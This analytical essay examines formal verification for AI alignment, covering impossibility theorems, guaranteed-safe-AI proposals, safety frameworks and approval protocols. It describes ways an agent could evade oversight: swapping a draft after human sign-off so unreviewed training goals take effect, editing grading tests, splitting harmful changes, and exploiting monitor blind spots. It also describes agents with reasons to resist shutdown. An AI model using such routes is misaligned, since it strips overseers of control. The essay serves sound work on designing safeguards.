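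Suppose the value of a policy runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing is worth 0.1. In the chosen language, a very short program describes a world in which doing anything leads to zero reward forever, so AIXI gives this world a 95% probability. Even if acting would be perfect in every other world, it is worth at most 0.05. AIXI therefore does nothing, and so never gets evidence that it is wrong.

An earlier result showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second where they diverge, and another does the reverse, so neither can do at least as well as the other everywhere. The earlier theorem was true, but an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

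Here formal work exposed the problem with a formal claim, and one of the two people who did that work invented AIXI. Someone could also have found the problem with Pareto optimality informally, by asking whether an obviously bad agent would count as Pareto optimal.

### Impossibility theorems

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible, and supports this with five groups of theorems. The first theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A policy is "robustly $\epsilon$-safe" if no input, and nothing within a distance $\epsilon$ of an input, leads to a catastrophic output. According to the theorem, the set of such policies has measure zero in the space of the network's parameters, so a network with random parameters has probability zero of being safe in this sense.

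With that definition, the theorem is false. Take the small network

$$f(x) = a \max(0,\, wx + b) + c,$$

where $x$ is between 0 and 1, and suppose that only an output above 10 is catastrophic. If $a$, $w$, $b$ and $c$ are all between −1 and 1, the output can't exceed 3. The safe networks therefore include a whole four-dimensional box of parameters, which doesn't have measure zero.

The proof is meant to show that every safe network has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it. The argument is that because a small change in the parameters can reduce the safety margin, such a change can always use it up. This doesn't follow if the network has margin to spare. Even if unsafe networks were always nearby, the safe ones might not have measure zero. There are fractions arbitrarily close to every irrational number, but a random number between 0 and 1 is almost certain to be irrational.

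Yao also tested 50,000 random policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing a hazard. This definition of safety is looser than the theorem's, so the test doesn't directly contradict the theorem. Yao presents the result as support, but policies that turn up 186 times in 50,000 are rare, which is very different from having measure zero.

The paper says that a Lean verification of its main theorems was in progress. Lean should reject the faulty step, but it would probably accept another of Yao's theorems, which says that only one in $2^{2^m}$ policies is perfectly safe if the policies answer yes or no to inputs of $m$ bits. The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem assumes that exactly one policy is safe, whereas safety in the ordinary sense rules out some behavior and leaves the rest open. For example, if inputs have two bits and safety only requires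 answering "no" when both are 1, eight of the 16 possible policies are safe.

Yao's theorem about verification is sounder. Yao proves that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete if policies can compute any yes-or-no function of $m$ bits. As far as anyone knows, any method that works for every policy will therefore sometimes take an impractically long time. The proof turns any logical formula into a policy that acts safely only on inputs that make the formula true. Checking the policy is then as hard as checking whether the formula is always true, which is a famously hard problem.

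This is a worst-case result about a method that would have to work for every policy. It doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check, and checking the networks in the box above takes one line.

The result covers perfect safety and error rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the input length in bits. That threshold is about one in a billion for 30-bit inputs and one in $10^{30}$ for 100-bit inputs. Yao thinks society will demand a one-in-a-billion error rate from powerful systems, and says that checking for it is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem doesn't cover that rate when inputs are longer than 30 bits. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, however long the inputs are.

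Random tests would provide little evidence of how a system would fare against an adversary who searches for the rare input that causes a disaster. Yao argues that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would search for such inputs itself, which is the best reason to care about worst cases.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, is much more careful about what impossibility means. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval in finite time.

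One example is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved, is true. A gatekeeper can run it for a million steps without seeing the forbidden operation and still not know whether the program is safe.

Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem doesn't show, among other things, that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it and was not typical. A gatekeeper can also refuse any program it can't check. This would block some harmless programs, but few people need an assistant that tests Goldbach's conjecture while it is able to take a dangerous action.

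Citations can blur these distinctions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Yao only for the result about verification, and says that such results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann also accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Both statements are accurate, but they appear under the heading "Alignment is not solvable", and readers who see only the title or heading will infer a stronger claim.

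### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Other researchers hope to prove that AI systems *are* safe. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The proof may instead show that the probability of harm is below some limit.

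The last part depends entirely on the first two. If the world model leaves out a way of causing harm, the system can still cause harm that way even if the proof is correct, as happened with WPA2.

Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only way to control AI systems much more capable than people. Such a system would supply a design along with a proof that the design meets people's requirements. A simple program could check the proof, so people wouldn't have to understand or trust the system. Their examples of such designs include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens.

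Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for a proof to guarantee what will happen in it. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

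Proving safety is even harder in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence harmless, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements of it. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

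One reply is that this objection applies to a stronger claim than the proposals make. Proving that a synthesizer will refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens but not for new ones, which are what people fear most from advanced AI.

Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This also answers much of the worry raised by the impossibility theorems, which are about methods that must handle every possible program. He added that physicists already have accurate laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Other participants in the discussion doubted that anyone could connect those laws to complicated events in a way that would support a proof.

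A more specific objection is that proving a program will never harm any other system is much harder than proving it does what it should, even under attack. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and the proof would have to cover every such database. When pressed, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the chips that AI runs on. A critic answered that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

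Dickson's objection is therefore strong against promises about what will happen in the world, but much weaker against promises about a lock, a chip or a list. The narrower promises are still useful, because limiting who can use powerful chips would limit what a dangerous AI system could do.

In the same discussion, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. They were right, and finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle. But nobody seems to have published a proof that a deployed AI system keeps the risk of some physical harm below a stated level. Most successful proofs about deployed systems still concern software and protocols, where designers can write down most of what the result depends on.

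## Which alignment proposals would gain from formal specification

Most alignment proposals combine a trained model with a procedure that people or programs follow. Designers can often describe the procedure as exactly as they would a security protocol, even if nobody can describe what the model has learned. The benefit of formally specifying a proposal therefore depends largely on how much of its safety comes from the procedure.

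### Four conditions

Formal specification is most likely to repay the effort if:

1. Designers can state the goal exactly.
2. They can list the moves open to each party.
3. The likely failures come from the order of events, the parties' incentives or cases that nobody considered, and not from how a trained network generalizes to new situations.
4. Somebody can check the assumptions in the real system.

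Earlier cases suggest that formal specification requires a defined goal and behavior that can be written down. ISO/IEC 9798 didn't define authentication, so researchers had to choose definitions before they could call anything a flaw. Chord failed after ordinary sequences of nodes joining and failing, which people can specify and a program can search. Such a search wouldn't reveal when a reward model's scores stop matching what people want, because that depends on what the network learned.

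Checkable assumptions matter most when formal work finds nothing wrong, because a clean result is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

The ratings below are judgments. "Partly" usually means that the procedure meets the condition and the trained model doesn't.

| Proposal | Exact goal | Known moves | Failures from order, incentives or missing cases | Checkable assumptions | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
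| Shutdown and human approval | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | High |
| If-then safety commitments | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Fairly high |
| Oversight by several AI systems | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Moderate |
| Written constitutions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Moderate |
| Iterated amplification | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Moderate |
| Reward and feedback schemes | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Fairly low |
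| Interpretability-based checks | No | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Low |

### Shutdown and human approval

In an approval procedure, an AI agent proposes actions, and separate software decides which ones need a person's consent. The design in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) classifies each action as authorized, denied or needing approval, and saves the agent's state while waiting for the person's answer. Shutdown procedures are similar, except that the person decides whether to stop the agent.

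*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) gives an exact rule for sorting a proposed action $x$:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{deny} & \text{if any matching rule forbids } x \\ \text{review} & \text{otherwise, if a matching rule requires review, evidence is missing, or no rule matches} \\ \text{allow} & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

The words "no rule matches" specify what happens to an action nobody thought of, which a prose policy could easily leave open. By comparison, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proves that no request can skip its checks, but assumes that the rules cover everything and never contradict each other. Sending unmatched actions to a person avoids the need for complete rules but creates more approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many of these requests start approving them by reflex.

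Real approval systems have failed in ways that a specification might reveal. *ASTELD* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities in the AI agent OpenClaw that let it run something different from the command its user saw and approved. The paper treats it as an open question whether anyone can formally specify what correct approval means. A small example suggests that at least a partial specification is possible.

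An agent is harder to shut down when it has a reason to interfere. The theorems about shutdown can show which preferences would give it such a reason, but not which preferences training will produce.

### A worked example: signing off on training goals

Suppose a company lets AI agents draft changes to the goals it uses to train its next model, but requires human sign-off before any change takes effect. The simplest formal specification has three variables: $g$ is the goals in force, $d$ is the current draft, and $s$ records whether a reviewer has signed off.

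An agent can write or edit the draft at any time. A reviewer can read the draft and sign off, which sets $s$ to "yes". If $s$ is "yes", the training system can put the draft into force, after which it resets $s$ to "no".

Let $A$ be the set of versions that a reviewer has read and approved, including the original goals $G_0$. The required property is that $g$ always belongs to $A$.

| Step | Event | $d$ | $s$ | $A$ | $g$ |
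|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent drafts $G_1$ | $G_1$ | no | $G_0$ | $G_0$ |
| 2 | The reviewer reads $G_1$ and signs off | $G_1$ | yes | $G_0, G_1$ | $G_0$ |
| 3 | The agent edits the draft | $G_2$ | yes | $G_0, G_1$ | $G_0$ |
| 4 | The system puts the draft into force | $G_2$ | no | $G_0, G_1$ | $G_2$ |

At step 4, no reviewer has seen the new goals. Yet everyone followed the rule as written, since a person signed off before the change took effect. As with the car key, a weaker property would have passed. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites a researcher named Kumar, who reproduced this kind of substitution in software for AI agents.

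Resetting $s$ whenever the agent edits the draft fixes this only if reading and signing happen at the same instant. If the reviewer spends an hour reading $G_1$, the agent can switch to $G_2$ just before the reviewer clicks "approve", and the sign-off then applies to $G_2$. A specification that combines reading and signing into one step would not reveal this flaw, much as ZooKeeper's official specification did not reveal flaws that arose between steps it had combined.

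A better repair ties the sign-off to the text. The system saves the version it shows the reviewer, and when the reviewer signs, it copies that version into a new variable $a$, which replaces $s$. The system puts a draft into force only if $d = a$, and then empties $a$. Only versions that a reviewer has read and approved can enter $a$, and $g$ can change only to the version in $a$. So $g$ always belongs to $A$, however many drafts the agent writes.

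Emptying $a$ matters too. If the system kept a permanent list of approved versions, $g$ would still always belong to $A$, but an agent could bring back $G_1$ after reviewers had replaced it to fix a mistake. To prevent this, the company must also require that changes never outnumber sign-offs. This is the same requirement as $u \le p$ for the car key, and the repaired design satisfies it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a running system with a similar design. The system can make its own policy stricter automatically, but a person must merge any change that loosens it. Each action also needs a single-use token tied to that action. A checker searched all 291 states of a small model and found no violations. It also caught three deliberately broken versions, with traces of four, five and eight steps, so unlike NuBuild, it wasn't passing everything.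 However, the properties in the 291-state check concern tokens and a supervisor's power to stop an agent, not the rule about loosening the policy, which is closest to this example.

The sign-off model leaves out a good deal:

- The approved text might refer to a grading program, which the agent could edit without touching the text. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* describes defenses that extend an approval to what a file depends on.
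- An agent could divide a harmful change into ten parts that each look harmless. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for human approval in general.
- The reviewer might not understand the change. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines correct approval by the operation and its target, and admits that harmful content written to an approved target would pass.
- A system in which nobody ever signs off would satisfy both properties, so the company also needs a liveness property.
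- A model trained on the approved goals may still learn different ones.

The first two could go into a larger model. The last can't, because it depends on how the network generalizes.

### If-then safety commitments

Many AI developers promise to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches some dangerous capability. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer might promise stronger security and real-time monitoring if a model could help novices build biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

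Writing a threshold is difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic set one for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a further change in July, after discussion raised the case where progress is steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this case doesn't meet the threshold.

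Informal review found both problems, but only after publication. Writing the threshold as a formula would have required choosing what doubles and what to compare it with, so both questions would probably have come up earlier. The current policy is more exact. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from 9 times the effective computing power, doubling the rate means improving as much in a year as they would from about 81 times the power. But there is still no agreed measure of AI capabilities to use in the formula.

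A specification can also show what a company has not promised. Consider the property that Anthropic never deploys a "highly capable" model without a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The July policy allows this sequence:

1. Anthropic develops such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must delay deployment until it has a strong argument.
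2. During the delay, a competitor with weak safeguards catches up.
3. Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so the commitment to delay ends.
4. Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' safety measures before going ahead, but only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong ones. This competitor doesn't, so Anthropic may deploy.

This is deliberate. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stop while others continue, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If its case for going ahead relied heavily on what competitors were doing, its board and an oversight trust would have to approve the risk report. But a reader could easily take "we will delay" as a stronger promise than it is. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund contrast the new policy with the old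 one's commitment to pause.

Careful reading can expose gaps like this without a formal language. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow an action. They found that the framework lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the company's safety advisory group and reject the group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. The paper's title is harsher than this finding alone justifies. Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", an objection that applies to any voluntary policy.

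Companies can also change their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared frameworks from twelve companies and found that some appeared to have weakened commitments without explanation. *Silent Revision* (2026) gives the example of an Anthropic commitment to delete model weights. The company removed it after announcing only that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class. If companies published formal versions of their frameworks, a program could list every situation in which the new version requires less than the old one, though companies could still break their promises.

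### Oversight by several AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and refer difficult cases to people. In August 2026, OpenAI described a setup in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each token. The detectors send possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries.

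The procedure for handling an alert is easy to specify. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing something concerning. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Dangerous activity could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met these targets. A specification would also have to cover what happens if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI's post doesn't mention an automatic pause, though the company may have one.

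Whether the detectors notice the right things is a separate question. If two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of dangerous actions will get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. A specification states the independence assumption explicitly, so developers can test it on known examples, but a capable model might find blind spots that the tests don't cover. The debate theorems likewise don't establish what training will produce.

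### Written constitutions

A constitution, or model specification, is a document that describes how an AI system should behave. Developers use it to train models and to judge their answers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are current examples.

These documents resemble laws, which people have more experience turning into code. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a language for laws that calculate something, such as a tax or a benefit. Such laws often state a general rule first and list the exceptions later, and the language follows that order. Programmers work alongside lawyers and put each piece of code next to the paragraph it implements.

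Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of law and several executive orders, into a program. They found no differences when they compared its results with the official online simulator's. They then read the simulator's source code and found that it ignored an exception that exempts families with one child in overseas territories from an income cap. The maintainers fixed the error.

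The mistake was therefore in the code, not the law. The researchers found it by close reading rather than through a proof or by comparing results, though having just written the same rules themselves probably helped them notice the missing exception. Translating a law into code also forces programmers to make choices, and *Rules, Computation and Politics* identifies three kinds that had gone unnoticed in the program for French housing benefits. Merigoux (2022) reports that turning 106 pages of housing-benefit rules into 7,000 lines of code took only one and a half to two person-months.

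*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) looks for problems in the law itself. Its program applied a US tax rule on home sales to varied facts and found that a couple's tax exclusion could fall below the sum of their individual limits, depending on when one spouse had last used the exclusion. The paper counts this as an inconsistency, but the law generally lets people use the exclusion only once every two years, so Congress may have intended the result.

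Constitutions are harder to translate into a formal language because they depend on words like "should" and "typically". In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue that the translation would lose the distinctions these words make. They keep OpenAI's rules in English but give each one an authority level, a situation in which it applies and a required behavior. Two rules are inconsistent if they have equal authority and both apply in some situation where no response can satisfy both.

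The 405 rules make more than 80,000 pairs, so Xie and colleagues grouped related rules and used an AI model to look for conflicts within each group. It found 13 possible conflicts, and people confirmed five. OpenAI's staff responded positively to all five and began discussing them internally. In one, a user asks a model to comment some code and wants only code back, but the code contains a syntax error. Under one rule, the model must not change anything the user didn't ask it to change, but under another, code should typically run.

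The word "typically" leaves some room to argue that this isn't a contradiction, which supports keeping the original wording. But the definition considers only two rules at a time. If one rule requires an answer to mention A or B, another forbids A and a third forbids B, the three conflict even though any two are compatible. A logic program would detect this immediately.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used experiments instead. They wrote over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and looked for cases where leading models disagreed. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five failed to clearly comply with OpenAI's own rules in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions or unclear wording in the rules. Xie and colleagues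 object that models can disagree because of how developers trained them, and can agree even when the rules conflict. However, the experiments test how models apply vague words, which no check of the rules alone can do.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones and giving these to copies of an AI model. Developers train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, then use copies of the new model to answer harder questions. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol divides questions similarly, but has two AI systems compete over the answers.

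Designers can specify who answers each question, what that person or model can see, and how to combine the answers. Even a crude version reveals a problem. Suppose that the first model is wrong 1% of the time, each question divides into ten parts, and every part has to be right. If errors are independent, the person combines the answers perfectly and training copies the group exactly, the next model is wrong

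$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$$

of the time, and the one after that is wrong $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of the time.

The scheme therefore needs some way to correct errors. Asking several copies and taking a vote would help if their mistakes were independent, but copies of one model will often make the same mistake. A specification can state how independent the mistakes must be, but only experiments can test whether they are. The specification also can't establish that the trained model will imitate the group faithfully on questions harder than those in its training.

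### Reward and feedback schemes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main scheme of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect unsafe behavior across more tasks, and training models not to exploit weaknesses in graders and tools.

People train AI systems with feedback largely because they can't state exactly what they want, so they can't formally specify most of the goal. The software around the reward is a better candidate. If a program grades an agent's code by running tests, a specification could require that the agent can never edit the tests or read the expected results. A model checker could then look for a sequence of permitted actions that lets the agent do either.

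Mathematical models of the incentives can also help. The analysis of raters who see only part of an agent's work identified overjustification, which is easy to miss in prose. That analysis was done by hand, and a machine check would have added little.

### Interpretability-based checks

Researchers can examine a network's internal activity for signs of deception or other unwanted behavior. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes plans for alignment assessments that use this kind of evidence, and OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors of internal activity.

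A specification would need to define deception exactly in terms of a network's numbers, and no such definition is generally accepted. Designers can still specify how developers use the check. If developers train a model for another week after it passes and then deploy it, they repeat the sign-off mistake, because they haven't checked the version they deploy. Tying each result to a particular version prevents this but doesn't make the check more reliable.

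### Whether this work should be a priority

Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer who made several attempts to solve alignment, each lasting at least a couple of months, thinks that formal verification for alignment is "the trick that never works". *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* lists these mistakes:

1. People worry about the gap between the specification and the program, when the gap between the world and the specification does more harm.
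2. They think a proof obliges them to believe its conclusion. Dougherty treats a proof that nobody understands as one more piece of evidence.
3. They forget that users want a product and not a proof. Proofs are slow and expensive, so companies that insist on them may lose to those that don't.
4. They assume that a specification language can express what they care about.

The first mistake is the most serious, and WPA2 is a good example. The second matters less for counterexample traces, which people can check themselves. As for the third, AI-written formalizations now take much less work to produce, although somebody still has to read the statements. The fourth applies to goals like avoiding deception, Dougherty's example, but not to the sign-off rule.

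Dougherty's title refers to formal proof rather than formal verification in general. In the comments, Dougherty explained this choice by admitting to only a couple of hours' thought about model checking and a related technique. An engineer who works on autonomous car software replied that formal methods are useful for the ordinary code around a neural network, for example to show that the code doesn't leak memory and always finishes on time. Dougherty agreed and suggested throwing "the kitchen sink" at that code.

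Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is much more optimistic. AI systems produce arguments faster than people can read them, but if an argument is written in Lean, a program can check the proof and people need to check only the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, though its proof is hundreds of pages long. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and thinks deciding what to ask may remain a human job.

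This is a good case for checking arguments that AI systems write, but a weaker one for alignment schemes, because their statements are rarely short. Even the small sign-off model needs several variables, a list of moves and two properties, and it still leaves out important things. Miranda also thinks most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be described formally. Dougherty's objection is about what people can express with the languages and tools they have now, so they could both be right.

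A commenter on Dougherty's post suggested putting current alignment proposals and their unstated assumptions into a proof assistant, at least as a teaching tool. Dougherty doubted that this would help with the hard parts of alignment, and added that "formal methods do not second guess assumptions." The commenter agreed that assumptions often don't match the real world, and made a more modest suggestion to list the assumptions each approach needs and rank the approaches by how well grounded those assumptions are. Researchers could use such a list to decide which assumptions to test, though it wouldn't show which ones are true.
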